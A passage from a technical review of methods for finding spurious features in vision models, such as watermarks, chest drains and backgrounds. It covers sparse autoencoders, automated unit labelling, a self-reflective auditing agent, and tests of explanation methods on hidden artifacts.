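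In heatmaps of carton photographs, the fourth subspace highlighted the watermark. The team then labelled 100 more carton images by hand and found the watermark in 42. The subspace's contribution distinguished these from the rest with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best cluster from an older method that groups whole heatmaps. With so few images, each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04, so the difference is not decisive. The result shows that the subspace largely isolated the watermark, but it is weaker evidence that the method can flag unknown artifacts, because the team already knew about the watermark from earlier research.

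The team planted watermarks later in this study, to test a repair. They pasted the marks at half opacity onto validation photographs of crates, envelopes, packets and safes, which VGG16 tends to confuse with cartons. The network never trained on these copies. With marks on 25% of these photographs, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the fourth subspace's contribution from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and the improvement was larger with marks on 50% of the photographs. The 25% and 50% rates apply only to the repair test, so they don't show how often a mark must appear in training before a search can find it.

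The repair also showed that the subspace contained evidence about cartons that was unrelated to the watermark, so the team subtracted only the part of the subspace's contribution that exceeded the average for carton images.

### Chest drains and a shortlist of latents

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, without changing how often drains occurred among the pneumothorax images. The AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain and 0.77 when none did. Both test sets had the same number of images without a pneumothorax. On X-rays from another collection, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66. Classifiers can therefore use drains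 as a shortcut even when no experimenter has planted the correlation.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) strengthened the link between drains and pneumothorax by selecting images. Their training set has 1,152 CheXpert X-rays, of which 576 show both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 show neither. The drains are real, but the perfect correlation is artificial. They froze the encoder, RAD-DINO, and trained only a linear classifier on its output. The experiment therefore tests whether a search can find a shortcut that a new classifier takes from an existing encoder, not whether an encoder's own training left a trace.

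The search had three steps:

1. The team trained a top-*k* SAE on RAD-DINO's output, with 12,288 latents of which 64 could be active at a time.
2. They kept the 120 latents whose peak activation best separated pneumothorax images from the others, using only the disease label.
3. A language model looked at the five training X-rays on which each of these latents was most active, with the active patches highlighted, and gave the latent a score from 0 to 10.

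The team had the language model do the third step twice, with different prompts. In one, they told it that every pneumothorax case in the training data had a chest drain, and asked how specifically the latent marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. In the other, they asked how clearly the latent marked a cue that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. They did not mention drains in this prompt, although their examples of such cues included medical devices. With both prompts, the team kept latents that scored at least 8.

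The prompt about drains yielded 24 latents and the general prompt yielded 38, with 18 in common. The general prompt also picked out latents for electrodes, printed text and image borders. The drain prompt tests isolation, as defined here, because it names the artifact. The general prompt comes much closer to testing flagging, although its mention of medical devices was a fairly general hint. Given that prompt and a disease label, the procedure narrowed 12,288 latents to 38, including several for drains.

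Next, the team tested whether the chosen latents led to the right direction in activation space. They ranked 600 other X-rays by the activity of these latents, separately for patients with and without a pneumothorax. They then paired high-ranking images with low-ranking ones and computed the difference in activations for each pair. The average difference gave one direction, and the main ways the differences varied gave seven more. For comparison, they measured the drain direction from drain labels.

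The eight directions together captured nearly all of the labelled drain direction. Its projection onto them had a length of 0.982 with the drain prompt and 0.983 with the general prompt, where 1 would mean it lay entirely within them. Eight random directions in RAD-DINO's 768-dimensional output would typically give about 0.10. Both calculations used the same 600 images, so chance features of those images could have raised the agreement. The result also concerns a combination of many latents and does not show how well any single one matches drains.

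The method is also harder to use on unfamiliar data because the team needed drain labels to select the 600 images, though the language model didn't see them. These images contained equal numbers of patients with each combination of pneumothorax and drain. In the 1,152 training images, all pneumothorax patients have a drain, so ranking them by drain activity would not separate patients with drains from patients without.

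Finally, the team trained new classifiers on the 1,152 images with a penalty for relying on the directions found. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. Ordinary training reached 33.3%, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. With directions from either prompt, several versions of the penalty matched or exceeded the balanced result.

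This shows that the search found directions the classifier had used. It is weaker evidence that the method beats balanced data. Each group has only 25 test patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points. The team also chose the number of directions on a validation set of the same size. Even the balanced classifier did only slightly better than guessing on its worst group.

### Backgrounds in CLIP

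Two studies decomposed CLIP encoders and tested the result on Waterbirds, a dataset in which water and land backgrounds mostly match the type of bird. The backgrounds are planted, but neither encoder was trained on these images. Both studies classified the birds by comparing images with class names, so any reliance on background came from CLIP's original training.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on each of CLIP's layers. They divided the Waterbirds training images by background and selected each latent *j* whose average activation was higher on one background by more than a threshold *τ*:

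$$\mathbb{E}[f_j(x)\mid \text{background present}] > \mathbb{E}[f_j(x)\mid \text{background absent}]+\tau$$

They then set the selected latents to zero. Because the selection uses background labels, the spurious feature is already known, and the experiment tests only whether the SAE isolated the background well enough for zeroing those latents to remove it.

Gentile and colleagues worked with CLIP's weights and used no images to find their directions. Each attention head in CLIP has a matrix that determines what information it copies from one part of the image to another. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions, each with a strength:

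$$W=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

To interpret a direction, they described it as a sparse sum of concept names, using CLIP's own vectors for those names. Their algorithm adds one name at a time, choosing the name *γ* with the highest value of

$$\langle \mathbf{r},\gamma\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\langle\gamma,s\rangle$$

Here **r** is the part of the direction not yet explained and *S* is the set of names already chosen. The first term favours names that explain more of the direction, and the second favours names related to those already in the set.

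They used a language model to judge which directions mattered for a task, and for Waterbirds they removed those whose names related to the background. They used no image labels to choose these directions, but their criterion specified the background. The method therefore isolated and named background directions, but it did not independently identify the background as the problem.

| Method | Overall accuracy before and after | Worst-group accuracy before and after |
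|---|---|---|
| Joseph and colleagues: SAE latents, best layer | 68.8% → 72.0% | 22.4% → 24.6% |
| Gentile and colleagues: directions in the weights | 73.5% → 82.7% | 47.9% → 70.6% |
| Gentile and colleagues: the same number of random directions | 73.5% → 72.0% | 47.9% → 45.1% |
| Gentile and colleagues: whole attention heads, chosen by an earlier method | 73.5% → 81.8% | 47.9% → 68.0% |

The studies used CLIP models of different sizes, so the table can't show which method is better. Removing random directions lowered accuracy slightly, so the choice of directions mattered. But removing selected directions within heads raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.6 points more than removing the whole heads, so much of the background information seems to be in a few heads.

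The SAE's gain was small even in its best layer. When Joseph and colleagues accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 36.6%. Their selection rule may partly explain the modest results. It compares backgrounds without separating the types of bird, so it can select latents that respond to the birds instead, as in Zaigrajew and colleagues' first attempt. Switching off such latents removes evidence about the class.

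The same team had more success with printed text. They wrote misleading words on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and selected latents that were more active with the words than without. They then added latents with similar directions, for a total of 495, about 1% of the dictionary. Switching these off raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one collection of photographs with misleading labels, and lowered it by only 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet images. CLIP had learned to read from its captions, so here too the planted text was used only to select latents, not to train the encoder. The result also shows that an SAE can split one kind of artifact across hundreds of latents.

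### Withheld object classes in DINOv3

Beattie and colleagues compared SAEs with simpler methods on many known features at once, without planting any. They ran ImageNet photographs through DINOv3, an encoder trained without captions, and trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the patch activations. They then checked whether any latent matched the object classes in ADE20K, a separate image collection with a class label for every pixel.

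To test isolation, they used the labels to choose the best latent for each class on the training images, then scored it on the validation images. The score is average precision, which is high when patches of the class activate the latent more strongly than other patches do. *k*-means divides the activations into clusters, PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which they vary most, and SemiNMF approximates them as combinations of parts with non-negative weights.

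| Method | Encoder | Mean average precision | Classes with average precision of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-means | DINOv3 | 0.031 | 2.6% |
| PCA | DINOv3 | 0.093 | 7.9% |
| SemiNMF | DINOv3 | 0.088 | 7.9% |
| Standard SAE | DINOv3 | 0.224 | 26.4% |
| Matryoshka top-*k* SAE | DINOv3 | 0.389 | 57.6% |
| Matryoshka top-*k* SAE | Perception Encoder | 0.110 | 9.2% |

The SAEs clearly did best, but better features were only part of the reason. PCA had at most 1,024 directions, so the SAEs had many more chances to match a class. *k*-means had as many clusters as the SAE had latents, but it assigns each patch to one cluster, which makes it hard to represent a patch with several features.

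Adding the Matryoshka design to the standard SAE raised the share of recovered classes from 26.4% to 40.5%, and then adding the top-*k* rule raised it to 57.6%. The first increase fits the prediction that Matryoshka SAEs blend less, but the experiment did not measure blending, so other explanations are possible.

Perception Encoder (last row of the table) trains on images and text, like CLIP. Its SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than DINOv3's but recovered only about a sixth as many classes. An SAE design that isolates a planted watermark in one encoder could therefore miss it in another, even if it reconstructs the second encoder's activations more accurately.

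Beattie and colleagues also trained SAEs on about 56,000 photographs of fish and looked for latents that matched ten body parts. The best latents reached an average precision of at least 0.3 for seven of the parts, and scores were higher for common parts than for rare ones. Part of this difference comes from the score rather than from any effect of prevalence on the SAE, because precision is lower for rarer features even when a latent fires at the same rates with and without the feature.

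In a third experiment, they ranked latents without labels for the features they hoped to find. Some butterflies of the species *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* look almost identical, and biologists distinguish them by small details of the wings. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on about 25,000 butterfly images and ranked the latents by

$$\text{selectivity}=2\,\lvert\text{AUROC}-0.5\rvert$$

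where the AUROC measures how well a latent's peak activation separates the two species. An expert on the team then examined the top five latents for each of three look-alike pairs. In every pair, the first latent matched a known distinguishing feature, and so did 60–100% of the five.

This test of flagging succeeded, but on real features. Fel and colleagues used the same quantity to choose their 120 latents. That quantity ranks a watermark on the images of one species as highly as a genuine wing pattern, so it can flag an artifact but cannot identify it as spurious. They needed a language model for that step.

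### How often a mark must appear

None of these studies marked an encoder's own training images at several rates and then counted how often an SAE recovered the mark, so they don't directly show what injection rate an SAE needs.

The SAE loss does show what the answer depends on. Suppose a mark is present in a share *q* of the activations used to train the SAE, and adds a vector of length *m* that is perpendicular to everything else. Without a latent for the mark, its presence adds *m*² to the reconstruction error. With a latent of strength *f*, the cost is (*m* − *f*)² + *λf*, which is lowest at *f* = *m* − *λ*/2. Giving the mark its own latent therefore lowers the average loss by

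$$q\left(m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad\text{if } m>\frac{\lambda}{2}$$

and by nothing if the mark is weaker than that. Below this limit, the SAE will not learn a separate latent for the mark however often it appears. Above it, prevalence and strength can compensate for each other. With *λ* = 0.4, a mark of length 1 on 1% of the activations lowers the loss as much as a mark of length 0.5 on about 7%. Because the dictionary has a limited number of latents, the mark also has to lower the loss by more than other features that could use the same latent.

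What matters is how common the artifact is in the SAE's training data, which may differ from the encoder's. An encoder may have learned a hospital's watermark thoroughly, but an SAE trained on photographs without the watermark gets no training signal to represent it. Prevalence also falls when the SAE trains on patches. If a mark appears on 4% of images, covers 2 of 256 patches and affects only the activations of those patches, it is present in about 0.03% of the SAE's training data.

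Flagging has a threshold of its own. Suppose an SAE has a perfect latent for a mark that appears on a share *r* of one class and nowhere else. Ranked by how well it separates that class from the others, this latent has an AUROC of

$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

In the experiment with chest drains, *r* was 1, so a perfect drain latent would have been at the top of the list. At an injection rate of 10%, a perfect latent for the mark has an AUROC of only 0.55, and every latent that tracks the disease slightly better would rank above it. Even if an SAE isolated the mark perfectly, the mark's latent might not be among the 120 given to the language model.

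## Whether automated descriptions name the artifact

Even a latent that responds only to a timestamp is of little use to auditors until they know what it responds to. Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers use software to label them, but a label can be wrong even when the latent isolates the artifact.

### How a unit gets its label

The same methods work for neurons and for SAE latents, so "unit" covers both here. Most of them follow three steps:

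1. Run a large set of images through the encoder and keep those on which the unit is most active.
2. Crop each image to the region that activates the unit (some methods skip this step).
3. Turn the images into words, either by finding the closest term on a word list or by asking a vision-language model what the images have in common.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a word list. They average the CLIP embeddings *F*(*x*) of the unit's top images *E*, of which 30 were enough on ImageNet, and compare the average with CLIP's text embedding *T*(*t*) of each term *t*:

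$$\theta=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{x\in E}F(x),\qquad \text{score}(t)=\cos\big(\theta,T(t)\big)-\cos\big(\theta,T(\text{empty})\big)$$

Here "empty" means a prompt with no term in it. The term with the highest score becomes the label. If no term scores above zero, the unit stays unlabelled.

The latents of an SAE trained on CLIP's output can be named without using images. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) compare each latent's decoder column with CLIP's text embeddings of the 20,000 most common English words and choose the closest word as the name. The names were less accurate when the closest word was a poor match, so an auditor can treat a low similarity as a sign that the right word may not be on the list.

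### Three ways to mislabel a timestamp

Suppose a latent responds only to the timestamps that Pahde and colleagues pasted onto 1% of their melanoma images.

**The list has no suitable term.** A list of common single words probably contains "date", but that word can also mean a fruit or a romantic dinner. Among the ImageNet classes, the nearest term may be "digital clock".

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, start with ImageNet class names and then search for labels outside that list. A language model proposes a new label based on the scores so far, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the label's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general label, the method selects the label with the highest score. For 25% of units on average, the selected label was not on the starting list. One unit's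 label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". However, the method failed to discover a feature for graduation attire, which the team attributes partly to starting labels that were unrelated to it. The same could happen with a timestamp, which has little in common with most object names.

Leaving a unit unlabelled can be more useful than giving it the nearest wrong term. In an ImageNet classifier, the SemanticLens team inspected units that matched no term on their list and found some that responded to watermarks, palm trees or Indian people. All three appear alongside oxen in the training data, and the classifier used them to recognise oxen. The missing labels helped the team find these features, but a person had to name them.

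The images that most strongly activate the timestamp latent are all melanomas. If CLIP's embedding of a stamped melanoma is roughly a lesion part **l** plus a stamp part **s**, the average over these images is **l** + **s**. The lesion fills most of the picture, so **l** is probably much larger, and the best-matching description may be "dark lesion". Averaging more images doesn't help, because they all contain both parts.

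An auditor could subtract the average embedding of the whole class. With an injection rate of *r*, that average is **l** + *r***s**, which leaves

$$(\mathbf{l}+\mathbf{s})-(\mathbf{l}+r\mathbf{s})=(1-r)\,\mathbf{s}$$

This correction leaves 99% of the stamp part at an injection rate of 1%, 20% at a rate of 80%, and none at 100%. It needs class labels but no knowledge of the artifact. However, real embeddings are only approximately additive, so a small remainder could be undetectable against the variation between images. The equivalent for a vision-language model would be to also show it melanomas that do not activate the latent and ask how they differ from those that do.

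**The mark is small or has no clear location.** A timestamp of 40 by 8 pixels covers 0.6% of an image 224 pixels wide and high. SemanticLens crops each image to the region responsible for the activation, which makes the mark much more prominent. But cropping can remove the context that makes an image understandable, and Zaigrajew and colleagues blame it for vague labels from another method, such as "various perched creatures". Cropping also helps little with a reddish hue or a change in brightness, which can cover the whole image.

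### Artifacts that are already on the list

Labelling works better when the experimenter supplies the right term. A search for "watermark" with SemanticLens returned units for watermarks and other text laid over photographs. The team also searched a melanoma classifier for artifacts known from earlier studies, including rulers, plasters and reddened skin. They found units for all three, and the classifier used them.

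This tests isolation, because the list already named the artifacts. The later repair shows that labels can also miss part of an artifact. The team removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the classifier's penultimate layer because their labels matched artifacts, but adding a red hue to the images still lowered accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20%. The remaining neurons must still have carried much of the red signal, even though their labels did not match artifacts. Retraining the classifier on images with artifacts pasted at random reduced its sensitivity to artifacts much more than removing the neurons did.

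### Checking a label with generated images

If a label is right, pictures of what it describes should activate the unit. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this idea into a standard test. They give the label to an image generator, run the resulting pictures through the network, and compare the unit's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC for generated pictures against control images. The other is the mean activation difference:

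$$\text{MAD}=\frac{\text{mean on generated images}-\text{mean on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

The test itself was checked on output neurons, whose correct labels are the class names. In a ResNet-18, correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, compared with 0.47 and −0.11 for random labels.

Those labels were ImageNet classes, which image generators draw well. A prompt for a printed date may produce a calendar or a train ticket, with digits that fill the picture. A latent tuned to small digits in the corner of a photograph might not respond to these images, so the correct label would fail. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that their method can miss a concept that the generator fails to draw, for instance when the label is abstract, like "weighted axis".

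The choice of generator also affects the score. LINE's AUC on this test fell when it searched for labels with a different generator from the one used in the test, but its score on a measure without generated images stayed about the same. So some of LINE's advantage on this test came from using the same generator for both the search and the test.

With a planted artifact, the experimenter can avoid this problem by pasting the real mark onto clean images and measuring the unit's response. A person or a language model then only has to judge whether the label describes that mark.

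### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues designed sanity checks that also apply to these scores. A measure passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in both checks. Cosine similarity, intersection over union, F1 and correlation all passed. Both CoSy scores failed when half of a concept's labels were missing. The MAD fell for only 60% of units, and the AUC fell for slightly fewer.

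CoSy can score an overly narrow label about as well as the correct one because it counts every control image as a negative example, even if the image contains the concept. For example, if a unit responds to all printed text, pictures of printed dates activate it strongly and most control images don't, so the label "printed date" scores about as well as the correct label, "text".

A common alternative is to ask people whether a label fits the unit's top images. This measures only precision, so it has the opposite bias and favours labels that are too broad. "Melanoma" fits all the top images of the timestamp latent, so it would get a perfect score.

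A measure over the whole dataset can reveal the mistake. If the latent fires on every stamped melanoma and on nothing else, the F1 of the label "melanoma" is

$$F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

| Injection rate | F1 of "melanoma" | F1 of "timestamp" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A rare artifact is hard for an SAE to isolate, but if the SAE succeeds, the class name is easy to rule out as a label for the feature. When every image of the class carries the artifact, no score on that dataset can distinguish a label that names the class from one that names the artifact.

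How good LINE's labels look depends heavily on the measure. Averaged over six networks, they reached an AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, which uses generated pictures, compared with 0.76–0.84 for three older methods. But the correlation between a unit's activation and how well each image fitted the label was only about 0.05, compared with 0.02–0.04 for the older methods. The fit was estimated by another model, SigLIP, whose errors lower the correlation. Even so, a high AUC on generated pictures is weak evidence that a label describes what a unit does across a whole dataset.

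Scores that need no reference labels don't solve the problem either. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared established interpretability scores for vision SAEs with an automated labelling score they had validated in a user study. The established scores did not correlate with one another or with the labelling score.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

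In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) describe the behaviour of a whole model rather than single units. Their agent is a language model that can write code, query the model under study, find the ImageNet photographs that model scores highest, and generate or edit images. Given a model that detects suits, for example, the agent has to work out what else the model relies on.

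The agent works in a loop:

1. It looks at high-scoring images and lists hypotheses, such as "prefers suits in corporate settings".
2. It generates or edits images to test each hypothesis, then settles on a conclusion.
3. A separate language model writes ten image prompts that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low.
4. If the two groups' scores are too close, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

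In the suit example, the self-check found corporate scenes with low scores and other scenes with high scores. The agent went back to its experiments and concluded that the model gave higher scores to suits worn by men. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

#### The 130 models

Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with known preferences. They assembled each one from two existing networks, an object detector *O* and an attribute detector. For a bird detector that relies on beaches, the output is

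$$C(x)=\begin{cases}\text{random value from 0 to 0.1} & \text{no bird}\\ O(x) & \text{bird on a beach}\\ (1-\alpha)\,O(x) & \text{bird elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The paper is inconsistent about *α*. One appendix describes *α* = 1 as "no discount" but also reports that accuracy collapses as *α* rises above 0.5. The formula above comes from Li and colleagues' conference poster and agrees with the main text, where a higher *α* means stronger reliance. A bird that would score 0.8 on a beach scores 0.4 elsewhere at *α* = 0.5 and 0.08 at *α* = 0.9, which is no more than an image without a bird might get.

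The models cover 18 kinds of reliance. The published lists add up to 131 models, one more than the stated total.

| Group | Attributes | Models listed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red, green, blue, black, white | 25 | Red buses |
| Material | Wood, ceramic | 6 | Ceramic vases |
| Setting | Kitchen, living room, office, wilderness, city, beach | 33 | Birds on a beach |
| State | For instance open, flying or ridden | 7 | Vases with flowers |
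| People, usual association | Female, male, young, old | 30 | Aprons worn by women |
| People, reversed association | The same four | 30 | Aprons worn by men |

None of these is a watermark, a timestamp or another mark added to the image. For most models, a short text prompt specifies what the attribute detector should find, so a suitable description always exists. This removes two of the difficulties with timestamps, that a suitable word may be missing and that the mark may be too small to notice.

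#### Scores against simpler methods

The main measure, predictiveness, is the share of generated images on which the model behaves as a description predicts. Each description is used to generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. Li and colleagues compared the agent with three baselines: a description based only on the highest-scoring images, an agent without the self-check, and the best of ten such agents.

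The agent's predictiveness rose over successive rounds and ended above all three baselines, at both *α* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.5. Some of this rise is unsurprising, because the self-check that decides whether the agent continues is almost the same test as predictiveness. But the team also used predictiveness to choose the best of the ten simpler agents, and the self-checking agent still did better, so repeated attempts alone don't explain the gain.

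The agent's advantage was smaller in a second comparison, in which GPT-4 read the true description and two candidates, then chose the closer candidate. At *α* = 0.9 it preferred the agent's description 59–62% of the time, depending on the baseline, where 50% would mean no difference. This score also doesn't show how often the agent was right, because GPT-4 had to choose a description even when both were wrong.

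Li and colleagues did count correct answers in an additional experiment. They built five models that required two attributes together, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and five for which either attribute was enough.

| Models | Method | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes needed | Agent with self-check | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Both attributes needed | Agent without self-check | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
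| Either attribute enough | Agent with self-check | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Either attribute enough | Agent without self-check | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that the agent struggled with the "either" models because it stopped after finding one attribute. That fits only one of its four failures. In the other three, it found neither attribute. For the bench model, it reported "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is close to both answers but matches neither. A model could realistically have two independent shortcuts, and testing one attribute can then mislead because the other keeps the score high. With only five models of each type, the percentages are very rough, but the difference between the two types is large.

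#### Attributes that the agent found harder

The agent's descriptions were less predictive for the reversed associations, such as aprons worn by men, than for the usual ones, even after more rounds improved them. Li and colleagues think the language model's learned associations narrowed the hypotheses it generated. The image generator was also biased, and almost always produced a man when the prompt was "a person wearing a tie".

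To study this second problem, the team controlled how often the generator drew men while the agent examined a tie detector that relied on the presence of men. The agent found the reliance at every setting, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. If nearly every generated tie comes with a man, the agent has few images for testing how the detector responds to a tie without one. A watermark could cause the same problem if the generator had learned to add it to pictures of the same class.

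The team also tested a cruder fault by replacing half of the agent's image prompts with empty text. The agent noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials.

These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed, so they probably understate what such an agent can do now. There seem to be no published results for newer agents on the 130 models. The closest recent evidence concerns a language model. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agent configurations to find 20 concepts among more than 131,000 SAE latents. The best agents came close to human experts at finding latents that separated a concept from similar texts, but were well behind at finding latents that could steer the model's output. They often designed sensible comparisons and then misread the measurements.

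#### What assembled models leave out

Li and colleagues built the reliance into the formula, so they know that it exists and how strong it is. They don't have to check whether a network learned the mark, which is difficult in most planted-artifact tests. But no model in the benchmark learned a correlation from marked data. The models therefore have no injection rate or prevalence, and the results can't show how common an artifact must be before the agent finds it.

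The assembled models' reliance on the attribute is also unusually consistent and strong. In a trained network, a background can become entangled with the object, and the network may rely on it only when the object is hard to recognise. The assembled models' score falls by the same proportion whenever the attribute detector does not find the attribute. At *α* = 0.9 this reduction is 90%, whereas the truck logos in Kauffmann and colleagues' study had only a small effect on CLIP.

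The benchmark also cannot test the labelling of latents, because the object detector and the attribute detector are separate networks with no learned link between them. An SAE trained on the object detector might find a latent for beaches, but nothing in that network would connect the latent to the lower score for birds in other settings.

Li and colleagues also ran the agent on two trained models, CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8. The agent reported, for example, that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that YOLOv8 relies on crossings to detect pedestrians. The team checked five such descriptions on real photographs with and without the attribute described.

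| Model and concept | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The difference was in the expected direction every time, so the agent can describe reliance that a model acquired in training. But the size of the effect on generated images did not reliably predict its size on photographs, where it was smaller for all three CLIP concepts and larger for both YOLOv8 concepts. The photographs may also differ in other ways. For example, a pedestrian on a crossing is often easier to see than one elsewhere.

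The agent's instructions tell it to find a bias. They list types of bias, such as setting and demographics, and give a preference for surfboards on a beach as an example. Every model in the benchmark has a bias of this general sort, so the scores don't show how often the agent would report a bias in a model without one. Setting *α* to 0 would provide a control model, because the output would no longer depend on the attribute detector.

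## Searches for an undisclosed artifact, and false alarms

Someone who audits an unfamiliar model does not know which spurious features, if any, it has learned. A realistic test therefore keeps the artifact secret from the searcher and includes some models without one. If every model in the test relies on a watermark, a method that always reports a watermark gets a perfect score.

### Hidden tags, stripes and blurs

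In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a test that met both conditions. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur in one class of each dataset. The networks sorted the hand X-rays into five age groups, and the marked class was pre-puberty.

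To check what a network had learned, they added the artifact to images the network had placed in other classes and measured how often its prediction switched to the marked class. A network counted as relying on the artifact if more than 85% of predictions switched. Normal networks served as controls, and their switch rate had to stay below 10% for every class and all three artifacts.

The team tested three families of explanation:

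- Feature attribution methods produce heatmaps of the pixels that matter for a prediction. The team used four of them.
- TCAV, a concept activation method, starts from example images of a concept that the user chooses, such as a hospital tag, and measures how sensitive a class score is to it.
- Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction.

For heatmaps, they measured visual similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ranges below cover all four heatmap methods and all three datasets. A high value is good only in the first row.

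| Measure | What it compares | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Heatmap of a relying network on a marked image, and a mask of the artifact | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Heatmaps of a relying and a normal network on an unmarked image | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm | Heatmaps of a relying and a normal network on a marked image | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
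| False alarm against the mask | Heatmap of a normal network on a marked image, and a mask of the artifact | 0.41–0.81 | – |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag whether or not a network relied on it, so a user could not have told from a highlighted tag which network had the problem. With the plain gradient method on dog photographs, the heatmaps' match with the tag was 0.71 for networks that relied on it and 0.76 for normal ones.

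The cause-for-concern measure simulates the situation of a user who has only unmarked images. If the two networks' heatmaps look alike, that user gets no warning. But the measure has no baseline, and even two normal networks trained from different random starting points would produce somewhat different heatmaps.

The heatmaps failed on the blur even for a user who knew where to look, possibly because a blurred background has few edges to highlight. The size of the failure is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix seems to describe the same comparison and gives 0.49–0.92 for the hand X-rays.

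TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied examples of them, and it raised no false alarms in normal networks. It missed the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, its results did not differ significantly between networks that relied on an artifact and normal ones. Training-point ranking also depended on the user's choice of input. If the user chose a marked test image, the top of a relying network's list contained more marked training images.

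The team then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Relying model, uninformed | Relying model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
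| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who had been told about the artifact and saw TCAV scores rejected the model that relied on it. Participants who hadn't been told were a little more doubtful about that model when they saw heatmaps or TCAV scores, but their median rating was 3, which falls short of rejection. Participants who saw influential training images gave both models the same rating.

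### A more favourable result

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations can contain evidence of an unknown artifact even when people cannot see it. They also found that even a high value on one of the earlier measures, known-signal detection, could be meaningless. In a toy task, it was 1.000 for ideal heatmaps, which highlight exactly what the network uses, and 0.965 for pure noise.

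Their own measure, the Explainer Divergence Score, replaces the human user with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They generated explanations from 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to predict, from a single explanation, whether the network relied on the artifact. The score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

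The idea comes from information theory. If *P* and *Q* are the distributions of explanations from relying and normal networks, a perfect classifier's average loss, in bits, would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P, Q)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence *D*<sub>JS</sub> is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this ideal, so the team reported accuracy instead.

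They tested the score on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a corner square, a stripe or random noise as the artifact.

| Explanation | Score on dSprites | Score on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

All the scores are above 0.5. On 3dshapes, heatmaps identified with 100% accuracy which networks relied on the square, even from unmarked images of unrelated classes, in which a person would see nothing suspicious.

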